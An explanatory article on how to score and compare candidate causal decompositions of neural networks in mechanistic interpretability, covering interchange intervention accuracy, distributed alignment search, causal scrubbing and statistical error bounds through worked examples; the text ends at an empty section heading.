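# Scoring candidate causal decompositions of neural networks for interpretability

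## What a causal decomposition is and what a score has to measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A causal decomposition is a proposal about how a particular network works. It splits the network into parts or variables, gives each a job, and states how they affect one another. Such proposals come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks' internal computations as well as their outputs. Two researchers can easily arrive at different proposals for the same network. One way to compare them is to use a loss function, which assigns each proposal a number, with lower numbers being better.

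### Networks as causal graphs

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and passes the result on. These numbers are the network's activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a series of modules that each add their output to a shared running total called the residual stream. Attention modules move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each position.

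Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on every input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But knowing those facts is not enough to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly but still cannot say how the larger system behaves.

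*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a neural network's computation as a causal graph. The nodes are the input, the output and everything computed in between, and arrows run from each cause to its effects. The intermediate nodes are called mediators. The full graph is correct by construction but far too large to read, so researchers look for a smaller graph that keeps only the mediators that matter or groups many of them into one.

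Watching the network run is not enough to find that smaller graph. A neuron might be active whenever a text mentions Paris and yet have no influence on anything the network writes. An intervention settles the matter: the experimenter sets a mediator to a chosen value, lets the rest of the network run on from there, and records what changes. The usual measure is the indirect effect. For an input x, a mediator z with natural value z₁, a replacement value z₂ and some measure m of the output, it is

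IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that z takes on some other input.

In a blog post, the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum in an internal state L3, and then adds the third. The stored sum should be 4 on the input [1, 3, 5] and 9 on [4, 5, 6]. The experimenter runs the network on [1, 3, 5] but replaces the value in L3 with its value from [4, 5, 6]. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 5 = 14. If L3 instead stores the sum of the last two numbers, the output is 1 + 11 = 12. Without the replacement, the output is 9 under both hypotheses, so an ordinary test of addition cannot distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term behavioural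 faithfulness when an explanation matches the network's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness when it also matches the steps between.

### Why single neurons are often poor variables

The obvious candidates for variables are the neurons themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network small enough to show by hand what can go wrong. It receives two numbers, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. Two neurons compute

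H₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

H₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

and the output is H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, which counts as "true" when it is above zero. (The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) The network gets all four cases right: the output is 0.08 for [1, 1] and negative for the rest.

Suppose someone proposes that H₁ stores the first truth value and H₂ the second. We can test this by running the network on [0, 1] and replacing H₁ with 0.60, its value on [1, 1]. Both truth values should now be true, so the output should be "true". But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

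The network does store two truth values, but each neuron holds a mixture of both, so the hypothesis was wrong to assign one value to each neuron. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates the values. After the rotation, 0.94·H₁ + 0.34·H₂ equals x₁, and −0.34·H₁ + 0.94·H₂ equals x₂. Swapping the first combination instead of the first neuron gives an output of 0.08, as predicted, and every other swap of this kind also gives the predicted output. The failure of the neuron hypothesis is easy to miss, because swaps of H₁ give the predicted answer for fifteen of the sixteen ways to pair an input with another that supplies the replacement. A tester who tried eight of these pairs at random would have an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

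Larger networks show the same mixing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads, the units of an attention module, respond to several unrelated kinds of content. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

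### Directions and pieces of weight matrices

Two kinds of parts have largely replaced neurons in this work. One is a direction in activation space, like the turned axes above. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector h as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. The other is a unit of a transcoder, called a latent. A transcoder takes in a layer's input and approximates the layer's output using a small number of active latents. Neither method guarantees that its parts are causes. Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational, and showing that the network uses a direction found by an SAE requires an intervention.

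The other kind of part is a piece of the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that SAEs and transcoders replace the network's computation with one of a different mathematical form, which makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the weights that do the work. They split each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

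Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations point along its vector V and writes that amount along its vector U. The remainder Δ holds whatever the subcomponents don't cover, and training pushes it towards zero. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for concepts in superposition. In a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 24 matrices were split into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and on average 205 were active at each position in a text.

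The first weight matrix of the two-neuron network can be split into one piece that reads x₁ and writes (0.94, 0.34) and another that reads x₂ and writes (−0.34, 0.94). It can also be split into one piece per neuron. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the sum alone can't show which is better. On the input [1, 0], the first split reproduces the output with one active piece, while the second needs both. Penalising the number of active pieces therefore favours the first split, which matches the two concepts.

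### What a candidate must specify

Before anyone can score a candidate decomposition, its author must specify five things. The table lists them for the two-neuron network and for the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues.

| What the candidate states | Two-neuron network | Decomposed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or parts | Two stored truth values and an answer | 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of them in use |
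| Alignment map | The two turned axes carry the truth values (1 is true, 0 is false); an output above zero means "true" | Each subcomponent is a fixed piece of one weight matrix |
| Claimed dependences | The answer depends on both truth values, which do not affect each other | Which subcomponents the output needs on each input, and graphs of influence for selected behaviours |
| Labels | "The first input is true", "the second input is true" | Short descriptions, generated after training |
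| Inputs covered | All four pairs of truth values | Text like that in the training data, in passages of up to 512 tokens |

The alignment map is the part of an informal explanation that is most often vague, and no experiment can start without it. In the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues use, the map gives each variable of the explanation a set of places in the network and a function that translates the values found there into values of the variable. The explanation holds under that map if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the explanation.

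The dependences a candidate leaves out matter as much as those it includes, because an effect counts as an error only if the candidate has ruled it out. An author also has to fix the range of inputs in advance. Otherwise, they can answer every failed test by declaring the input out of scope. Labels need separate treatment because a good part can have a bad description. Sharkey and colleagues separate decomposing a network from describing its parts, and note that after a failed validation, either may need repair.

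### Whether one number can rank rival candidates

A single number can score a decomposition's causal claims on their own. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) shows how to build one from three choices: a distance between the predicted and actual results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the distances. One example is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps whose outcome matches the prediction.

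Their example shows how much a score depends on those choices. A simplified adder rounds both inputs down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its output matches the true sum, also rounded down to a multiple of ten, unless the last digits add up to ten or more, in which case it is off by ten. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. The largest error, which other researchers have used as the statistic, is 10. Another adder that was always off by 6 would have a higher average error but a lower maximum error.

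Correct causal predictions are also only one of the things that a user wants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates faithfulness to the network's computation from completeness, minimality and legibility, and each of the four rules out a candidate that would pass on the other three. A neat and readable story can be false. A true account of one small pathway can omit most of what produces the behaviour. The whole network, taken as a single part, is perfectly accurate and leaves nothing out, but nobody has decomposed anything. And a short, accurate list of parts may be one that no reader can put a name to. Writing D for the candidate, a loss that penalises all four failings has the form

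L(D) = a·C(D) + b·O(D) + c·K(D) + d·U(D)

where C measures wrong causal predictions, O what the candidate omits, K its complexity and U how unreadable its variables are. The weights a, b, c and d are positive numbers that somebody has to choose.

The weights set how much of one term the user would trade for another. Suppose one candidate has a causal error of 0.05 and a complexity of 0.40, another has 0.15 and 0.10, and the two are equal on the other terms. The first scores better if c, the weight on complexity, is less than a third of a, the weight on causal error. The second scores better if c is more than that. No experiment on the network can determine the correct weights, because they express what the user is willing to give up. The readability term also depends on the user. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which scores explanations by faithfulness and description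 length, divides the length into an objective component for structure and a subjective component for matching the parts to human concepts.

Even measures of the same quality can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that each of three common faithfulness criteria for feature attributions (explanations that state how much each input contributed to an output) can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. One well-behaved function, one input and three attributions are enough to produce all the reversals. For decompositions, the evidence is experimental. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests circuits, which are subgraphs of a network that are supposed to account for a behaviour, from four automated discovery methods. Its faithfulness score is KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's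 output distribution lies from the full network's. When the values outside the circuit were filled in from other inputs, the circuit with the worse performance on held-out data got the better score in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. When average values were used instead, the highest of those rates rose to 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Held-out performance is itself a test of outputs, so these figures do not show how often the score picks the wrong mechanism, but they do show that the way the outside values are filled in can change how the same circuits rank.

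*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on how to tell whether a high-level explanation is valid, and compared more than thirty candidate metrics on ten systems whose correct explanations are known. A single score can therefore rank competing decompositions only relative to a stated set of interventions, measures and weights, and anyone who publishes a score has to publish these with it.

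### Judging a candidate and searching for one

Researchers can use the same formula to evaluate a finished candidate or to guide the search for a new one. A finished candidate no longer changes, so its evaluation doesn't have to be fast or convenient. It can use fresh inputs, exact counts of active parts and ratings from human readers.

Researchers need search methods because there are too many candidates to judge one at a time. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible alignments for a current network astronomically large. Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced trial and error with gradient descent, which adjusts the rotated axes step by step to reduce the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues find their subcomponents in a similar way, using a weighted sum of five terms as the loss. None of the terms rewards readability, which the researchers assess afterwards.

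Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the candidate decomposition changes. The number of active parts, L0, is the natural measure of simplicity, but it stays constant under almost every small adjustment and then jumps, so its gradient can't guide the search. The standard SAE therefore penalises the total size of the coefficients instead. This penalty can fall without the decomposition becoming simpler. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active parts unchanged. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one, as Barez and colleagues explain, but a score that counts active parts directly doesn't need that constraint.

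## Testing whether the proposed variables have the effects claimed for them

Measuring the causal error term C(D) requires an experiment that a computer can repeat thousands of times and that a wrong candidate can fail. Most work on causal abstraction uses the interchange intervention. Swapping the stored sum in the three-number adder was one example of it. The general procedure has five steps.

1. Pick a base input b, a source input s and a variable V of the explanation.
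2. Run the network on s and record the activations at the place that the alignment map assigns to V.
3. Run the network on b, overwrite the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the later layers compute from there.
4. Make the same swap in the explanation: work out V's value on s, then run the explanation on b with V forced to that value.
5. Translate the network's output into the explanation's terms and check whether the two outputs agree.

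The explanation is usually a few lines of logic or arithmetic, so step 4 takes almost no computing time. Nearly all the time goes into running the network.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a variable V as

IIA(V) = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[ H(b; V ← V(s)) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← Π(V)(s)) ) ]

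H is the explanation, N is the network, and n is the number of possible inputs. Π(V) is the place in the network that carries V, the arrow marks a forced value, and κ translates the network's output into the explanation's terms. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to run, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

Their worked example is another two-neuron network that has to report whether two truth values are both true:

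H₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂

H₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂

The output is H₁ + H₂ − 1, and it counts as "true" only when it is above zero. The output is 0.05 on [1, 1] and −0.45 or lower on the other three inputs, so the network classifies every ordinary input correctly.

The hypothesis is that H₁ carries the first truth value and H₂ the second. After H₁ is swapped, the answer should be "true" if the source's first value and the base's second value are both 1. Four of the sixteen ordered pairs of inputs meet that condition.

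| Source | Base | H₁ (from source) | H₂ (from base) | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True, as predicted |
| [1, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | False, wrong |
| [1, 0] | [1, 1] | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | False, wrong |
| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | False, wrong |

The other twelve swaps of H₁ correctly give "false". Three swaps of H₂ also fail, so 6 of the 32 swaps fail and the IIA is 81.25%.

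The failures come from the two small coefficients. On [1, 1] the neurons sum to 1.05, but 0.10 of that comes from each neuron's slight response to the other input. Without this leakage the sum would be 0.95, below the threshold of 1. The network's correct answer therefore depends on the leakage, which the hypothesis leaves out.

Someone defending the hypothesis could reply that the failing states never arise in normal use. H₁ is 0.45 only on [1, 0] and H₂ is 0.50 only on [0, 1], so no single input produces both. That is true, but the hypothesis is about what each neuron carries. If H₁ carried only the first truth value, its value on [1, 0] would work just as well as its value on [1, 1]. The error is harmless for someone who only wants to predict answers to ordinary inputs. It matters a great deal to someone who plans to control the network by overwriting H₁. (A training step aimed at the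 failed swaps can bring IIA to 100%, but it does so by changing the network.)

### Choices that move the score

The neuron hypothesis's IIA of 81.25% is only two swaps better than the score of a worthless alignment. Suppose the explanation stays the same but its variables are aligned with places that have no effect on the output. Every swap then leaves the base's answer unchanged. The explanation predicts a changed answer in only 8 of the 32 swaps, so this alignment matches the other 24 and scores 75%.

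Other ways of counting the same 32 swaps give very different scores:

| Rule for counting | Score of the neuron hypothesis |
|---|---|
| All 32 swaps | 26 of 32 (81.25%) |
| All 32 swaps, reading an output of exactly zero as "true" | 30 of 32 (93.75%) |
| Only the swaps that should change the answer | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Ordered pairs of inputs, passing only if the swaps of both variables agree | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
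| Worst single swap | 0 |

The choice of input pairs has the largest effect in practice. Random pairs often share the value of the variable under test, or differ in a way that doesn't affect the answer, and swaps between such pairs mostly give an alignment credit for doing nothing. They can still show that a swap disturbs something it should leave alone, as in the third row of the earlier table. A sensible report therefore gives separate scores for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't, along with the score of a dead alignment.

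A score also depends on how it combines variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines IIA for each variable separately, so the scores show which part of an explanation is at fault. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swaps agree for every variable. This stricter test tends to penalise explanations with many variables, since each variable is another chance to fail.

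Exact causal abstraction requires agreement on every swap, so a single failure refutes it. This worst-case standard is a poor score when outcomes are either right or wrong, because nearly every imperfect candidate gets zero. It is more useful when disagreement is measured by degree, as with the adders' largest errors. An average can rank imperfect candidates, but it can also hide a small group of inputs on which the explanation always fails.

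The result also depends on how severe the intervention is. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and treated smaller versions of it as candidate explanations. One candidate kept the 256 neurons, out of 512 in a hidden layer, whose activations varied most. The test swapped each of these neurons with probability p in both the original network and the smaller one. With everything else unchanged, the two networks gave the same answer in 99.0% of trials when p was 0.1, but in only 68.9% when p was 0.5.

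Harsher swaps also made the choice of disagreement measure matter more. When p was 0.2 or less, Asiaee could not distinguish the scores, all between 0.94 and 0.99, from three such measures. At p = 0.5, counting changed answers gave a score of 0.674, while capped KL divergence gave 0.578.

### Learning the alignment

A low IIA can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the explanation is right and the alignment map looks in the wrong place. In the network with axes turned by 20 degrees, the map was at fault and a rotation cured it. Nobody could find such a rotation by eye in a layer with hundreds of neurons. Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation R and swaps values along the rotated axes. For one variable, the new activations are

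h* = R⁻¹[ (I − P)·R·h(b) + P·R·h(s) ]

where h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and I is the identity matrix. P keeps the k rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. In words, the method rotates both sets of activations, copies k coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back so that the rest of the network can use it.

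The training objective is to choose R so that the network gives high probability to the output that the explanation predicts after each swap:

minimise over R: Σ_b Σ_s −log p_N( H(b; V ← V(s)) | b, h ← h* )

This is the cross-entropy loss. It changes smoothly with R, so gradient descent can reduce it, whereas IIA jumps whenever an answer flips. Training changes only the alignment, while the network's weights and the explanation stay fixed.

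The first experiment used a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The network solved the task perfectly. Three explanations also solve it: one computes w = x and y = z separately and compares the results, one computes only w = x as an intermediate step, and one stores only the identity of w. DAS ruled out the explanation that stores w, whose IIA never exceeded 0.55 in any layer, where chance is about 0.50. The explanation with both equalities reached 1.00 in the first layer. The explanation with one equality reached 0.99, which is consistent with this result because both explanations compute w = x.

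Without a rotation, the researchers would have rejected the best explanation. When they tried groups of neighbouring neurons one after another, the highest IIA they found for the two equalities was 0.60. The neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

These figures are favourable because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The search can also inflate the score. In a wide enough layer, it raised IIA above chance even on a network with random weights.

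Researchers also have to choose k, the number of rotated coordinates per variable. In the sixteen-neuron version of the equality network, one coordinate per variable gave an IIA of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns a mask instead of requiring a separate training run for each value of k. The mask gives each rotated coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source, and gradient descent adjusts these numbers along with the rotation.

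A variable's label can be misleading even when the IIA is perfect. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. An explanation with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 1.00. The researchers then learned a second rotation inside the space that carried the word relation, to test whether a smaller part of it stored the identity of one of the words. The IIA was 0.98, which showed that the space stored the words themselves rather than the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave about 0.51, so that network does seem to store the relation.

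### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually force a change and check that the output changes to match. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, then measures how well the network still performs.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues illustrate this in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* with a network that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation can come from a run on any input.

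The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. It picks a reference input and works backwards from the output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which that part should have the same value as on the reference. It then repeats this for the parts that feed into that one, using the new input as the reference. Parts that don't matter under the hypothesis take their activations from a random input. The network therefore runs on a mix of different inputs, which are interchangeable if the hypothesis is right.

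Causal scrubbing requires a less detailed alignment map than IIA. The hypothesis has to state which part of the network corresponds to which part of the explanation, but not how to translate activations into values. Chan and colleagues accept that this makes the test weaker and that some false hypotheses will pass it. Vague hypotheses pass most easily because they permit few replacements. A hypothesis that splits a computation into three named steps permits more replacements than one that treats it as a single step, so it is more likely to fail. Scrubbing scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses of similar detail.

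Experimenters can also choose whether the irrelevant parts all take their activations from the same random input or each from a different one. Using different inputs breaks up more of the correlations between parts and so tests a stronger claim. Chan and colleagues use one random input for all the irrelevant parts that feed into the same node.

They measure the outcome as the share of loss recovered:

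share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original is the network's average loss on the task, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the network's outputs are paired with the correct answers to other inputs.

Take an invented yes/no classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, on data where "yes" and "no" are equally common. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. With shuffled answers, it is wrong half the time and its loss is 1.204. Suppose that scrubbing flips its answer in one run out of ten. The loss becomes 0.325, and the share recovered is

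(1.204 − 0.325) / (1.204 − 0.105) = 0.80

Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage of loss recovered means little as a fraction, so a score of 80% does not mean that the hypothesis explains 80% of the computation. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%. If scrubbing destroyed all the information and left a classifier that always answered "50% yes", the loss would be 0.693 and the score would still be 46%. This happens because the score is measured against shuffled answers, and a network that is confident in wrong answers has a higher loss than one that always answers 50%.

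They applied the method to a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Their broad account of the network held up well, but some of their more detailed claims about how it stores information did not. In some cases the score conflicted with their sense of how well they understood the network.

### Task loss or distance from the original outputs

The share of loss recovered measures how well the scrubbed network still performs the task. An alternative measure compares its output with the original network's on each input, for example by KL divergence, and can give a very different result.

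Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on three inputs and 0.1 on a fourth. Scrubbing then swaps the probabilities for the first and fourth inputs, so the right answer gets 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the fourth. The average loss hasn't changed, so the share of the loss recovered is 100%. But the network's preferred answer has flipped on half of the inputs, and the average KL divergence from the original outputs is 0.88. Giving each of the two answers a probability of 0.5 on every input would produce a lower divergence, 0.37.

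The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* analyses a realistic case in which a single neuron represents two variables at once, so each interferes with the other and causes errors. The analysis treats the interference as unexplained and replaces it with interference from other inputs. The errors then occur on different inputs, but their average size stays about the same, and so does the loss.

The researchers at Redwood knew of the alternative but preferred the average loss because of noise. If random quirks drive part of a network's output, matching the full output means explaining the quirks as well. A network with random weights does nothing interesting, but a score based on its full output would still require explaining everything it does. *interpretability science*, an essay on a personal website, objects that the share recovered is a single number in which opposite errors can cancel, and that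 it is hard to interpret without a reference distribution.

Average loss is a reasonable measure if the hypothesis is only about why the network does well on a task. But a candidate decomposition is usually meant to describe how the network arrives at all its outputs, including the wrong ones. A scrubbed network that does better than the original would raise the share recovered above 100%, even though it fails to reproduce the original's mistakes. The causal term of a loss function should therefore compare outputs on each input before averaging. The noise problem remains, but checking only whether the preferred answer stays the same can reduce it by ignoring small fluctuations. This check would also have caught both flipped answers in the example.

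### Finding the inputs that an explanation covers

An average also can't show where the failures are. An explanation with an IIA of 80% may fail occasionally on every kind of input, or it may be perfect on most kinds and useless on the rest. To locate the failures, Li and colleagues keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's own mistakes don't count against the explanation. Then they run swaps between all pairs of inputs in a sample and draw a graph in which two inputs are connected if the swaps agree in both directions. The explanation works within a set of inputs that are nearly all connected to one another. They call such a set a bucket and require it to have at least 98% of the possible connections.

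For the network with an IIA of 81.25%, the graph has four inputs and three connections, all leading to [0, 0]. No three inputs are all connected to one another, so the explanation doesn't hold over any sizeable region.

The first test was on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to evaluate the formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two groups according to whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, the answer equals o₃, so a place that carries only o₃ looks as if it carries the answer. If each of the three conditions is true half the time, such a place should score about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

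The researchers then added "o₁ and o₂" to the explanation as a variable and repeated the procedure on an earlier layer, where the buckets separated o₁ from o₂. They had now recovered the structure of the whole formula, starting from only the final answer. They could also conclude that the network computes the formula as (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, not as the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the relevant statement's position in the list. In a graph of 512 prompts, only 24% of the possible connections were present. Most prompts in the well-explained bucket asked about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for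 the six in between. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the bucket of a new prompt. Among prompts assigned to the well-explained bucket, IIA was 90% when the classifier used the statement's position and 98% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. Predicting the bucket for new prompts matters because selecting inputs that an explanation did well on is bound to raise its score on those inputs.

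The third test, a search for a place in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city, is less convincing. The alignment's IIA on held-out data was 14.3%, but one bucket of mainly English-speaking cities and another of mainly Spanish-speaking cities each scored around 98%. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the learned alignment had collapsed into a few language clusters. Inside a bucket with a single language, no swap should change the answer, so a place with no effect on the output would score just as well. The 98% therefore does not show that the alignment carries language correctly, even for English. The bucket from the Gemma test is better evidence, because swaps between prompts about different statements should change the answer.

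A report of a bucket score should therefore also give the share of inputs that the bucket covers and the share of its swaps that should change the answer. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 261,632 swaps for each variable on a sample of 512 inputs. Li and colleagues have so far applied it mostly to explanations with a single variable.

### Error bounds that allow for repeated checking

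Researchers rarely run every swap, so most published scores are estimates. If n is the number of randomly drawn swaps and each scores between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true average. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps. This guarantee, known as Hoeffding's bound, holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice people look at the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which favours lucky streaks.

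Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ. The simplest version divides the permitted error, δ, among all possible stopping points, giving the n-th a share of 6δ/(π²n²). This makes the intervals wider. After 5,000 swaps, the margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a sample size fixed beforehand.

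A second version is much tighter. For each possible true score m, it simulates a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against m. If B_t is the result of swap t and λ_t is the stake, chosen before that result is known, the gambler's money after n swaps is

K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) · (1 + λ₂(B₂ − m)) · … · (1 + λ_n(B_n − m))

If m is the true score, then the bets are fair and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ at 0.05, the method therefore discards every m for which the gambler's money has grown 20-fold. It discards wrong values of m quickly when results hardly vary, as with a candidate that is nearly always right.

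On the digit network at p = 0.1, the betting method needed 64 swaps to show that the candidate with 256 neurons had an agreement of at least 0.90, and the simpler sequence needed 1,141. For a threshold of 0.95, they needed 252 and 6,888. At p = 0.5, none of the candidates with neurons removed reached 0.90 by either method. The betting method's tighter bounds also helped to compare candidates. Asiaee ran two of them on the same swaps and found a difference of 0.033 between their scores. This is larger than the betting method's margin of 0.016 but smaller than the simpler sequence's margin of 0.067, so only the betting method shows which candidate is better.

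Asiaee tested the guarantee with 500 runs per setting, including runs that checked the interval after every ten swaps and stopped once it excluded a chosen value. At a 95% confidence level, the betting intervals contained the true score in 96.6% of those runs. The guarantee applies to a single candidate chosen beforehand, so someone who scores twenty candidates and reports the best one has to divide δ by twenty or use another correction.

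The bounds cover only sampling error. A certified score of 0.99 at p = 0.1 applies only to mild swaps, and Asiaee states that the method can't be used to determine whether the chosen metric captures the network's real mechanism.

The method also lets a researcher concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that the average still refers to the original mix of swaps. In a test over five runs, sampling based on earlier failures typically needed more swaps than purely random sampling. The median was 118 swaps, compared with 88 for random sampling, to show that a poor candidate scored below 0.70, and 3,800 compared with 1,217 to show that a borderline candidate scored at least 0.90.

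## Why correct causal predictions do not single out one decomposition

The easiest way to get a perfect causal score is to use the network as its own explanation. Every neuron becomes a variable, the alignment map sends each neuron to itself, and the claimed dependences are the network's own equations. Every swap in the explanation is then the same calculation as the swap in the network, so the outputs always agree and the IIA is 100%. Nobody learns anything from this explanation, but it can be used to test evaluation code, which has a bug if it reports any other IIA.

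Applying an invertible function to each layer's activations and rewriting the network's equations in terms of the transformed activations gives another exact account of the network. There are infinitely many such accounts, and the causal error C(D) is zero for all of them. At the other extreme, an explanation with no variables between input and output can't fail a swap, because it has no intermediate variables to swap. A loss function needs penalties for complexity and unreadable variables even to keep the network itself from getting the best score.

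### Counting the explanations of one small network

Candidates much simpler than the network can also tie for the top score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trains a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for a computer to check candidates by brute force.

The researchers first looked for circuits by running subnetworks on their own, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they worked out which logic gates each neuron in a circuit could represent, and often found more than one. For example, a neuron might add its two inputs, a and b, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes "a or b". If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "a and b". Later neurons rule out some of these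 readings, but an average of 535.8 per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and they listed 56 such formulas of limited depth. For this network they tested only two, looking for groups of neurons that carried the intermediate values. They found 159 distinct alignments with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each of the two formulas.

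Networks with wider hidden layers had more explanations. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts are too low because the search skipped the larger circuits.

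However, when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to four. A network with more to do has less spare capacity, so large language models may have fewer rival explanations than we would expect from their size, though nobody has counted them. The researchers also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Those layers have only three neurons each, so we can learn little about big networks from this result.

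Whether ties like these matter depends on the purpose. Physicists use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics side by side because the two make identical predictions, although they posit different basic quantities. Similarly, having 159 alignments to choose from might not matter to someone who only wants to predict or steer a network, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which steps the network goes through. Preferring the simplest candidate doesn't solve that problem. In these experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and one extra neuron seems too small a difference to justify rejecting an entirely different algorithm.

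### When two explanations count as the same

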